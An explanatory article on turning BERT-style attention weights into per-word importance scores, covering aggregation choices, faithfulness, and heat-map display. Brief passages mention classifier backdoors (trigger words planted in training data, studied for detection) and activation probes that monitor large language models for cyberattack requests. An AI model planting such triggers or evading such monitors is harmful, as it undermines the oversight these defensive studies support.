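# Averaged attention weights as word importance scores for text classifiers

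## What are attention weights, and why are they read as explanations?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "spam" or "not spam". Many classifiers are transformers, neural networks that build a representation of a text by repeatedly mixing information between its words. Attention weights are the proportions used in this mixing. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly one position in the text draws on another. Because the weights attach to words, people often use them to explain a classifier's decision. They average the weights over the parallel units that compute them to get one score per word, then colour each word by its score. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether these scores identify the words that influenced the decision.

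Most of the research concerns BERT and its close relatives. BERT is a network from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues presented in *BERT* (2018). The design is old for the field but still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) puts BERT-type classifiers first among five families of models for fast decisions such as spam filtering and safety checks. Specialised models of this kind can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a large language model typically needs half a second to five seconds.

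### From a review to a verdict

BERT first splits the review "a slow but superb film" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. It also adds two special tokens, [CLS] (for "classification") at the start and a separator at the end, so the review becomes seven tokens.

Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. This vector, called the embedding, is the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one that marks which of two input sentences it belongs to. At this stage the vector for "superb" holds no information about the rest of the review.

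Attention brings that information in. BERT takes the mechanism almost unchanged from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed the transformer for machine translation. The computation runs in several heads side by side. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for the information that a position requests, the key for what a position offers, and the value vector is the information that it actually passes on. The attention weight of position *i* on position *j* is

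$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query at position *i*, $k_j$ the key at position *j*, $d_k$ the length of these vectors and *n* the number of tokens. This function is the softmax. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of one position sum to 1. The square root is there because the dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores would push the softmax into a region where it barely responds to changes, which hampers training.

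Suppose that in one head the query of [CLS] yields scaled scores of 2 for "superb", 1 for "slow", 1 for the separator and 0 for each of the other four tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and four 1s, which add up to about 16.8. "Superb" therefore gets a weight of 0.44, "slow" and the separator get 0.16 each, and the remaining tokens get 0.06 each. Even a score of 0 produces a positive weight. Each weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the score of "slow" rose to 2, the weight of "superb" would fall to 0.34, although its own score had not changed.

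The head now multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The smaller BERT has twelve heads in each layer, and each head has its own matrices and so produces its own attention weights. Vaswani and colleagues used several heads because a single head has to average everything together, which keeps it from drawing on different kinds of information at different positions. The layer joins the twelve outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix.

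Two more components complete a layer. A residual connection adds the result of the attention step to the vector already at that position instead of replacing it. A feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a non-linear function and shrinks them back to 768. A second residual connection adds the block's input to its output. The smaller BERT has 12 such layers; the larger has 24, with 16 heads each. From the second layer on, attention mixes vectors that are already mixtures, so the vector at the position of "superb" no longer represents that word alone.

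The classifier makes its prediction from the final [CLS] vector. A linear layer uses this vector to compute one score per label, called a logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With two labels, the linear layer has 1,536 parameters, which are the only new ones a developer adds to BERT. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on books and Wikipedia, largely by having it fill in hidden words. The developer then trains the whole network on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. This matters particularly for [CLS], because its final vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

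A good explanation of a classifier's output would give each token's contribution, the signed amount by which the token moves the output toward or away from a class. In "a slow but superb film", we would expect "superb" to push toward the positive label and "slow" to push against it. An attention weight is instead one factor in an intermediate step, and the output also depends on the value vectors, residual connections, feed-forward blocks and final linear layer.

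### Why the weights look like an explanation

The smaller BERT has twelve layers of twelve heads, and each head produces a seven-by-seven grid of attention weights for the seven-token review, giving 7,056 weights in total. Explanations usually use far fewer. A common choice is the weights of [CLS] in the last layer, because the classifier bases its prediction on that position. These are then averaged over the heads to give one number per token.

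These weights are convenient to use as explanations. They are positive and sum to 1, so they look like shares of the classifier's decision, and a program can display them as shades of colour without further processing. They are attached to words, which readers understand, rather than to internal quantities that nobody can read directly. The classifier computes them anyway, whereas other measures of importance require additional runs.

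A better argument for reading the weights as explanations is that attention layers explicitly weight the representations of the inputs, so a high weight should mark an input that was important to the model. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, describe this as a common assumption. Within one head it is partly right, because a token with a weight near zero can add almost nothing to that head's output. The name "attention" also encourages this reading. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, remark that the weights appear to reveal what a model is "paying attention to", which makes it tempting to treat them as explanations. They also point out that softmax weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the predicted class from one that counts against it.

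### How the habit arose

The practice is older than the transformer. Early translation networks compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, which worked badly for long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) instead kept one vector per source word and had the network compute a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. For models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

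Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights as a grid of grey cells, with the English words along one side and the French words along the other. They took the bright cells to show which English words were "more important" for each French word. For "European Economic Area", the bright cells ran in reverse order, correctly matching the French "zone économique européenne". Anyone who knows both languages can check such a plot, because they know that "zone" translates "Area". Weights from a sentiment classifier can't be checked this way, because no particular word in a review corresponds to the predicted sentiment.

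Attention soon spread to other tasks, including text classification and sentiment analysis, as Brauwers and Frasincar (2022) describe in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*. The typical classifier of that period was a recurrent network that processed the words in both directions, with a single attention layer on top that gave each word one weight. The weighted sum of the word vectors went straight into the final linear layer. It was natural to read the weights as importance because each word had a single weight and only one step separated the weighted sum from the prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) lists papers from 2015 to 2020 that highlighted the inputs with the greatest weights to show a network's reasoning. Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is".

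Vaswani and colleagues were more cautious in 2017, writing only that, as a side benefit, attention "could yield more interpretable models". Their design, and BERT after it, made the weights less natural to read as explanations because each word now had many weights, spread over heads and layers. Getting a single number for a word required combining them. According to *Learning to Explain* (2026), earlier attention-based methods often averaged over the heads.

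Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights largely fail to explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the experiments did not establish this. In July 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues still used attention to score words in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*. They took the scores from BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained more extensively, to explain why a classifier had flagged a news sentence as biased.

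### Faithfulness and plausibility

Part of the disagreement comes from two different ideas of a good explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either without the other.

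In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) produced attention heat maps that looked sensible but misrepresented the model. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, so that nothing in the original text could predict the label. Then they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent classifier with an attention layer learned the task to over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%. A heat map of these weights puts about nine tenths of its colour on the other words, such as those about the beer and its taste. A reader would expect to see the colour there, but those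 words could not predict the label.

The classifier in this experiment was not a transformer, and the task was artificial, but ordinary data contain similar shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies of BERT classifiers for film reviews whose predictions depended little on the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". A developer needs a faithful map to find such a fault, because a map with "dull" and "predictable" in strong colour would look plausible but hide it.

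Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Improved user performance doesn't show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the system, although the highlighting would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

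Plausibility, by contrast, calls for human judgement. The usual standard is a rationale, the words that annotators marked as justifying a label. Chen and colleagues used a collection of 3,700 news sentences in which trained annotators had highlighted the biased phrases, and measured how well attention-based scores ranked the highlighted tokens above the others. A good result shows that the scores agree with the annotators but does not establish whether the classifier used those words. Raw attention weights are not always plausible. Chen and colleagues note that the highest weights often fall on function words and separators.

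Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so a counterexample can be found for every method. They think it is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

### The rival measures

Researchers compare attention with other methods of scoring words so that they can judge it by the classifier's behaviour instead of by human opinion. Five of these other methods appear often in the literature.

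Leave-one-out removes one token, runs the classifier again and records how much the output changes. It needs one additional run for every token.

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. It has one number for each entry of the embedding. Researchers reduce these numbers to a single score by taking the gradient's overall size or by multiplying the gradient by the embedding ("gradient times input"), which gives a score that can be positive or negative.

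The plain gradient can be close to zero when the classifier is already confident. Integrated gradients addresses this by moving in small steps from an empty baseline text to the real one, averaging the gradients along the way, and multiplying the average by the difference between the two texts.

LIME masks many random subsets of the words, records the classifier's output for each altered text, and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that model are the word scores.

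SHAP treats the words as players in a game whose payoff is the classifier's output. Each word's score is an estimate of its Shapley value, the average change in the output when the word is added to different combinations of the other words.

The five methods define importance differently and often disagree, so none of them is a neutral standard. Bastings and colleagues give an example in which a BERT classifier is applied to a film review containing the name "Eastwood". The name is the most important token in the sentence when ranked by gradient size. Gradient times input and LIME both give it the lowest score, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle.

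## How are the heads averaged into one score per word?

Reducing the smaller BERT's 144 grids of attention weights to one score per word takes seven steps, most of which involve a choice that can change the result.

A small invented example shows what the choices change. The review "charming but dull" becomes five tokens: [CLS], "charming", "but", "dull" and the separator, [SEP]. To keep the numbers few, the classifier has one layer with two heads. These are the attention weights of [CLS] on each token:

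| | [CLS] | charming | but | dull | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | .05 | .60 | .05 | .10 | .20 |
| Head 2 | .05 | .10 | .05 | .30 | .50 |
| Average | .05 | .35 | .05 | .20 | .35 |

### The seven steps

1. Extract the attention matrices. The classifier has to run in a mode that returns them, and fast attention code often does not. Such code works through the text in blocks and never stores the full grid of weights, which saves a great deal of memory. For a text of 512 tokens, the longest that BERT accepts, the 144 grids hold 37.7 million numbers. The usual remedy is to switch to a slower, plain implementation, which software libraries label "eager". *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), a study of question answering over several documents, does this but limits the cost by computing the weights of only one position.

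Another option is to use the scores from before the softmax. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, try this because it yields negative as well as positive numbers. But the sign means little, because adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the attention weights unchanged. A score below zero therefore doesn't mean the word counts against the predicted class.

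2. Average over the heads. The score of token *t* is

   $$s_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_t^{(k)}$$

   where *K* is the number of heads and $\alpha_t^{(k)}$ is the weight on token *t* in head *k*. Some researchers sum the heads instead. Every sum is exactly *K* times the average, so the tokens keep the same order. In the example, the sums are .70 for "charming" and .40 for "dull", twice their averages. Mylonas and colleagues leave summing out of their comparison for this reason.

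Taking the maximum across heads is a common alternative, and it can rank the words differently. A word with a weight of .30 in both heads has a higher average than a word with .50 in one head and 0 in the other, but a lower maximum. Lopardo and colleagues warn that the two operations can lead to very different explanations. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, prefer the maximum because it preserves a strong weight from one specialised head that an average would dilute. Multiplying the weights has the opposite effect, since a near-zero weight in any one head brings the word's score close to zero. Another option is to use a single head.

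3. Choose a layer or combine several. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, use only the last layer, on the grounds that a network's representations become more abstract with depth. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, average over all layers. They look for trigger words, which an attacker has planted in the training data to make the classifier give a chosen label. An average over all layers gives the first layer, whose input vectors each stand for a single token, the same influence as the last, whose input vectors are all mixtures.

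When every operation is a mean, the order does not affect the scores. Averaging twelve heads and then twelve layers gives the same result as averaging all 144 grids at once. If any operation is a maximum or a product, a different order can produce different scores.

4. Take the [CLS] row. A row of the grid holds the weights of one position on every token. Mylonas and colleagues list three alternatives. The [CLS] column shows how strongly each token draws on [CLS]. The mean and the maximum of each column measure how much attention a token receives from all positions. Das and colleagues use column sums, which rank the tokens as column means do. Columns, unlike rows, need not sum to 1.

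The alternatives make little sense in the last layer. The classifier uses only the final [CLS] vector, so the other rows of that layer cannot affect its output. In a five-token input, four of the five weights averaged in each column come from those rows. *Learning to Explain* takes both the [CLS] row and the [CLS] column from each of the last layer's twelve heads, and trains a small network to predict human rationales from these 24 numbers per token. The column weights may help predict what annotators marked, but only the weight of [CLS] on itself can affect the classifier's output.

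The other rows do matter in earlier layers, because their results can reach [CLS] later. They also matter in the last layer if a classifier uses the final vectors of all tokens. For classifiers that do not predict from [CLS] alone, Bhan and colleagues suggest averaging all the attention weights.

5. Drop the special tokens. In the example, [CLS] and [SEP] hold .40 of the averaged attention, and [SEP] ties with "charming" for the highest score. Special tokens often collect a large share of the attention, and colouring them tells a reader nothing about the review. Leaving them in would at least show how much of the attention went to the words.

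6. Merge word pieces. BERT splits words that are missing from its vocabulary, but a reader expects one score per word. Suppose it splits "charmless" into "charm" and "less", with scores of .20 and .15, while "dull" has .25. Adding the pieces gives "charmless" .35 and puts it first. Taking their maximum gives it .20 and puts "dull" first. A sum keeps the total unchanged but favours words with many pieces, which tend to be rare words. Bujel, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2021), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling for Transformer-based Sentence Classifiers*, chose the maximum because it worked well on their development data. *Learning to Explain* avoids the choice by scoring pieces separately. For comparison with annotators, it treats every piece of a marked word as marked.

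7. Renormalise. Dividing the remaining scores by their total makes them sum to 1 again. The three words of the example have .60 between them, so "charming" gets .583, "but" .083 and "dull" .333. The order stays the same, but the scores no longer show how much attention the words received. They would be identical if the words had held .06 of the attention instead of .60. Lan and colleagues use a different scale and express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean for the text.

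Renormalising after averaging also gives some heads more influence than others. Head 1 places .75 of its attention on the three words and head 2 only .45, so head 1 has more influence on the final scores. Renormalising each head before averaging would give them equal influence. The table compares the scores from this and the other ways of treating the heads. All the scores exclude the special tokens and sum to 1.

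| Treatment of the heads | charming | but | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (or sum) | .583 | .083 | .333 |
| Maximum | .632 | .053 | .316 |
| Product | .649 | .027 | .324 |
| Each head renormalised, then mean | .511 | .089 | .400 |
| Head 1 only | .800 | .067 | .133 |
| Head 2 only | .222 | .111 | .667 |

Every method that uses both heads ranks "charming" first, but its lead over "dull" varies from .11 to .32. Head 2 alone ranks "dull" above "charming".

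### 784 maps of the same text

Mylonas and colleagues counted how many different sets of scores such choices allow. For the heads, they consider the mean, the product and the selection of any one of the *H* heads, which makes 2 + *H* options. The same operations on *M* layers give 2 + *M* options, and there are four ways to turn the final grid into a list of scores. The total is

$$(2 + H) \times (2 + M) \times 4$$

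The smaller BERT, with twelve heads and twelve layers, has 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 possible maps. The larger BERT has 18 × 26 × 4 = 1,872. Some of these maps may be identical for a particular text, but all come from a single run of the same classifier.

Of the 784 combinations, 576 use one head in one layer. Others select a head by its number and then average or multiply over the layers, which is hard to justify because head 3 in one layer has no special relation to head 3 in the next. The count leaves out the maximum over heads, the scores before the softmax and all the choices about special tokens and word pieces. Two developers could therefore show quite different maps for the same prediction and correctly describe both as the classifier's attention.

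Optimus Prime, a method proposed by Mylonas and colleagues, computes all the maps for a text and keeps the one that scores highest on a measure of faithfulness to the classifier's behaviour. Its default is the mean over heads, the mean over layers and the [CLS] row, which it replaces when another combination scores higher. The measure applies leave-one-out to the predicted probability. A map's score rises when removing a token with a positive score lowers the probability, and falls when removing it raises the probability. The method divides each of these changes by the token's rank, so mistakes about the top words lower the map's score most.

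This selection takes a lot of computation because it uses leave-one-out, and a developer who can run leave-one-out on every text may not need attention at all. The developer can instead choose the best combination once, on a set of sample texts, and use it for all later texts. This keeps the computation for each later text low, but it assumes that one combination suits them all.

### Use in published classifiers

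*HateXplain* (2020) scores each token by the attention it receives from [CLS] in BERT's last layer and takes the five highest-scoring tokens as the model's rationale. It compares these tokens with annotators' rationales in its collection of about 20,000 social media posts, labelled as hateful, offensive or normal.

Bhan and colleagues later named the averaged version CLS-A and tested whether it helps people classify texts. CLS-A averages the heads in the last layer and takes the [CLS] row. By 2026 this had become a standard baseline. *Learning to Explain* includes averaged last-layer weights among the thirteen methods it compares with its own and describes them as the simplest approach based on attention.

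*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir et al., 2025) trains BERT's attention weights to serve as explanations. It adds a training penalty that grows as the [CLS] row of the attention matrix differs more from the annotators' rationale. The main version applies the penalty to head 7 of layer 8. A variant applies it to the average of all heads in a layer, with similar results.

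With the penalty, the main version scored 0.539 for overlap with the annotators' words, against 0.130 for the attention of an ordinary BERT. This is a large gain in plausibility, which the training directly rewarded. The evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Removing the highlighted words affected the prediction slightly less than it did for the ordinary BERT (0.417 against 0.447), but the highlighted words alone preserved the prediction better. A classifier can learn to place attention on the expected words in one head while relying on the other 143 for its prediction.

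### Classifiers built on decoders

Many newer classifiers use a decoder, the type of transformer behind chatbots, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. A [CLS] token at the start could draw only on itself, so these classifiers usually predict from the last token, the only one that can draw on the whole text. The averaging procedure then uses the last row of the grid instead of the [CLS] row.

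Column means and sums are misleading here because early tokens can receive attention from more positions than late ones. Suppose a text has five tokens and each position spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.28 in total, and the last receives only 0.20.

Another problem is that the first token in a decoder is often a special token, which tends to absorb a disproportionate share of the attention. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), which examines models that process both images and text, averages over the heads, sets this token's column to zero and then averages over the layers. The paper keeps only the last row for each word a model generates.

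A language model can also classify a text by writing the label as its answer. In that case, the row to read is the one for the position from which the model predicts the label, usually the last token of the prompt. Part of the attention goes to the instructions, because the prompt contains more than the text. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* therefore divides the prompt into sections, such as the instruction, the question and each document, and averages the weights within each section as well as over the heads. Averaging keeps a long document from scoring highly just because it has more tokens.

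Lan and colleagues developed their method for this kind of model and tested it on question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They take the maximum over the heads in every layer and multiply these maximums across layers, so a token scores highly only if at least one head attends to it strongly in most layers. To keep a single near-zero maximum from bringing the whole score close to zero, they first multiply each maximum by 0.8 and add 0.2. If the model has already written part of its answer, some of the attention goes to those words, and Lan and colleagues divide that share equally among the input tokens. This correction is rough because the written words may not depend equally on all input tokens.

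### Classifiers that end in attention pooling

In some classifiers, the last step is an attention layer that combines the vectors of all tokens into a prediction. Researchers now use this design to monitor large language models. They train a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the larger model's activations, which are the vectors it computes for each token. The larger model already computes these vectors, so a probe adds very little computation.

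Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes from Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. One of their designs has several attention heads and computes

$$f = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j^{(h)} \, (v_h \cdot y_j), \qquad \alpha_j^{(h)} = \frac{\exp(q_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} \exp(q_h \cdot y_m)}$$

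Here $y_j$ is the activation vector of token *j* after a small feed-forward network has transformed it. Each head *h* has a query $q_h$ and a vector $v_h$, both learned in training. The query is the same for every text, whereas BERT computes a new one for every position. Each head therefore has one weight per token instead of one per pair of tokens. There is only one such layer, so averaging over the heads is enough to give one score per token.

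In this design, however, the exact contribution of each token's vector is available at no extra cost. The product $v_h \cdot y_j$ is a single number, positive or negative, and the output is a sum of these numbers multiplied by their weights. The contribution of token *j* is

$$c_j = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_j^{(h)} \, (v_h \cdot y_j)$$

and the contributions of all tokens add up to the output *f*.

Suppose that, with the weights from "charming but dull", $v_h \cdot y_j$ is 2 in head 1 and −1 in head 2 for "charming", and −1 and −3 for "dull". The contribution of "charming" is then .60 × 2 − .10 × 1 = 1.1, and that of "dull" is −.10 × 1 − .30 × 3 = −1.0. These contributions are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, but the averaged weights, .35 and .20, make "charming" look almost twice as important as "dull".

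A simpler probe gives every token the same weight. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that scores each token and averages the scores, and notes that the token scores can be drawn as a heat map. This map shows each token's signed contribution, whereas a map of the probe's weights would colour every word the same. *ReLope* (2026) trains an attention probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, and initially sets the probe's query close to zero, which makes the weights almost uniform until training changes them.

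Even an exact contribution belongs to a token's vector, which also carries information from the preceding tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes this about probes on forecasting models. In "charming but dull", a large contribution at the position of "dull" could partly reflect "charming but".

Bujel and colleagues saw an effect of this mixing when they placed a single attention layer on top of RoBERTa. They trained the classifier to detect sentences that express uncertainty and checked whether the attention scores identified the words that annotators had marked as signs of uncertainty. Before normalisation, each score lies between 0 and 1 independently of the others, and in one excerpt every token, including the comma, had a score of .99. Bujel and colleagues attribute this to the transformer layers below, which had already spread the information over all tokens.

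Squaring the scores before normalising them, and training the classifier that way, separated high-scoring words from the rest much more clearly. For instance, two tokens scoring .9 and .3 receive .75 and .25 of the weight without squaring, and .90 and .10 with it. In the same excerpt, "may" and "seems" still scored .99, "not" scored .94, and all other tokens fell to .15 or less. On a 100-point measure of how well the scores ranked the words annotators had marked above the rest, the result rose from 20 to 91, while accuracy on whole sentences hardly changed.

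The weights within each head also generally become more even as the number of heads grows. *Attention Probes*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, finds this by comparing probes with one, two and eight heads. The eight-head probe is mostly more accurate than a probe that averages all tokens, while the one-head probe has mixed results. EleutherAI shows examples of highly weighted tokens only for one-head probes, which need no averaging across heads. On a collection of short biographies, one such probe attended to words related to gender.

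Kramár and colleagues found that softmax weights caused false alarms on long texts, and they tried replacements that also change what an explanation should show. In one design, each head uses only the token with the highest value of $v_h \cdot y_j$, so listing one token per head fully describes the final step. Another computes attention-weighted averages within sliding windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest average. Words outside that window do not enter the output, but averaging their attention weights over the heads would still colour them on a map.

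## How are the scores drawn as heat maps, and do the maps help readers?

A heat map gives each word a background colour whose strength depends on the word's score. The usual method varies only the saturation. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed readers maps of this kind in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. A score of 0 left the background white, a score of 1 made it pure red, and scores in between produced shades of pink. Averaged attention scores need rescaling first, because they sum to 1 over the whole text. The average score in a text of 100 words is therefore .01, which would produce a shade that a reader could not tell from white.

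### Choosing a scale

The table applies three scales to the scores of "charming but dull" from the previous section.

| | charming | but | dull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention score | .583 | .083 | .333 |
| Divided by the text's maximum | 1 | .14 | .57 |
| Min-max | 1 | 0 | .50 |
| Multiple of an even share | 1.75 | .25 | 1.00 |

Dividing by the maximum keeps the ratios between scores, so "charming", which has seven times the score of "but", gets seven times the saturation. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score from every score and divides the result by the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The lowest-scoring word is therefore always white, however much attention it received.

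Min-max scaling can also turn tiny differences into strong contrasts. Suppose five words score .21, .20, .20, .20 and .19. Dividing by the maximum gives saturations between .90 and 1, which correctly look almost uniform. Min-max scaling gives 1, .50, .50, .50 and 0, so a reader would see one important word and one irrelevant word even though all five received nearly equal attention.

Both scales give the strongest word in every text the full colour, so colours cannot be compared between texts. A scale shared across texts makes them comparable. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used one for SHAP scores in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*. They divided every score by .405, the largest in their data, so a score of about .20 produced half saturation in any sentence. However, with a shared scale, one extreme score makes all the other texts pale.

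A shared scale has a further problem for attention scores, which depend on the length of the text. It draws every word with a score of .02 in the same shade, but that score is twice an even share of the attention (.01) in a text of 100 words and only a fifth of an even share (.10) in a text of ten words.

Multiplying each score by the number of words in the text corrects for length. The result is 1 for a word with exactly an even share, 2 for the word in the long text and 0.2 for the word in the short one. This also changes how "dull" looks in the example, because it received exactly an even share but the two scales based on the text's own range colour it at half strength or more. The highest possible result still depends on length, from 10 in a ten-word text to 100 in a hundred-word text, so the program needs an upper limit beyond which the colour stops getting stronger.

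### One colour or two

Some methods produce both positive and negative scores, which can be drawn in two colours. In a study of fake hotel reviews, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) did this for a linear classifier, colouring words green if they counted toward "genuine" and red if they counted toward "deceptive". For averaged attention they used only shades of blue, because the weights have no sign.

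A red-green scale would mislead here because it needs a midpoint, and attention has no natural one. If a program sets the midpoint at an equal share of attention for each word, "charming" turns green, "but" turns red and "dull" stays neutral. The red would mean only that "but" received less attention than average, yet a reader would conclude that "but" counts against a positive verdict and that "dull" makes no difference. The same mistake can occur with any rescaling that produces negative numbers, including the standard deviations that Lan and colleagues use.

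### From words to sentences

In a long document, a map of single words is hard to take in, so a program may colour whole sentences instead. It first has to pool the word scores in each sentence, and the choice of operation matters as much as it does for word pieces. If a document has a 20-word sentence that holds .60 of the attention and a five-word sentence that holds .40, summing ranks the long sentence first, while averaging ranks the short one first, with .08 per word against .03.

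The sum measures how much attention went to the sentence, but it tends to be higher for long sentences. Here the long sentence has 80% of the words and only 60% of the attention, so it received less than its proportional share despite its higher total. The mean avoids this problem, but it can be low even when the sentence contains a decisive word, if most of the other words are weak. The maximum reflects such a word but ignores the rest of the sentence.

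### What the tools display

Several free tools draw attention weights, and they do not all show the same quantity.

BertViz, which Jesse Vig presented in 2019, draws lines between tokens, with stronger lines for greater weights. It has separate views for one head, for the whole model, and for the queries and keys inside a head. According to a comparison in *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces* (Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues, 2021), it does not display averages over heads or the predicted probabilities. This makes it better for studying individual heads than for explaining a classifier's prediction. The lines also become crowded in long texts, since one head has 10,000 weights for a text of 100 tokens.

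*T³-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) colours the tokens instead. When the user clicks on a token, the saturation of the others shows how strongly the clicked token attends to them. Twenty language researchers who watched a demonstration praised this display, particularly for longer documents. The tool can also colour words by their gradients. Researchers looking for errors in a topic classifier chose this option and found that the classifier had labelled a business text as sport because of job titles such as "hockey player".

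AttViz, the tool of Škrlj and colleagues, comes closer to the averaging procedure. It prints the text with a bar of class probabilities above and one coloured row per head below. Another view plots each token's mean, maximum and minimum over the heads, so a user can see how far the heads differ from their average. But AttViz takes its scores from the diagonal of the attention grid, which holds each token's weight on itself. A high score means that a position drew mostly on its own vector, whether or not [CLS] drew on it, so an AttViz map can differ completely from a map of the [CLS] row.

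Two examples from AttViz also show that unsigned colours don't indicate which class a word supports. In a news text that BERT classified as politics, the highlighted tokens included "development", "uk" and "poorer". In one that it classified as business, they included "trillion" and "uk". Škrlj and colleagues link the highlighted tokens to the predicted topic in both cases, but the map cannot show whether "uk" supported politics, business, both or neither.

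Captum, a software library for explaining neural networks, has a tutorial that compares attention with another measure. It draws one grid for each head of a BERT model that answers questions, with the tokens along both sides and a colour bar showing the numerical scale. To summarise a layer, it squares the weights of all the heads, adds them and takes the square root. This gives a single strong head more influence than a mean does. For example, weights of .60 and .10 give .61, while .35 and .35 give .49, although both pairs have a mean of .35.

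In these grids, the strongest colours fall on the diagonal and the separator. The tutorial then draws a second set of grids, which show how the attention weights affect one chosen output. The diagonal and the separator no longer stand out in this set, which the tutorial calls more meaningful. This judgement is based on how the grids look for a single question, so it mainly concerns plausibility.

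### How readers judge the colours

Even a well-chosen scale works only if readers see what it encodes. Schuff and colleagues tested this with 50 crowdworkers, who each saw 150 sentences from online reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colours were random, so they had no systematic connection with a word's length or meaning, and any effect of these properties on the ratings was a misreading.

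Saturation had by far the strongest influence on the ratings, as it should. But people gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and rated words with a strongly positive or negative meaning as more important than neutral words of the same colour. One participant gave a deeply coloured full stop only a 3, saying it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

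A word's meaning affects how important it looks on a heat map, which is a particular concern for sentiment classifiers. On a map of a film review, readers will see "superb" as more important than its colour warrants and "the" as less important. This shifts their reading of the map toward what they expect, so they are less likely to notice when it is unfaithful to the classifier.

Readers also judged each colour relative to the others in the sentence, giving a word with the same saturation a lower rating when other words had stronger colours. This weakens the case for a shared scale, because readers may not use the information it preserves. The effect appeared again when Schuff and colleagues based the colours on integrated gradients instead of choosing them at random, but not in a German version of the study. The effect of word length appeared in all three experiments.

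The colour of one word can also change how important its neighbour looks. Jacovi and colleagues asked 100 people to rate words in coloured Wikipedia sentences. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured word made an unrelated neighbour look less important. Within a fixed phrase such as "New York", a strong colour on the first word could instead make the second look more important. Colours based on SHAP scores also produced both effects, but in different positions. Jacovi and colleagues therefore question whether explanations should keep scoring single words.

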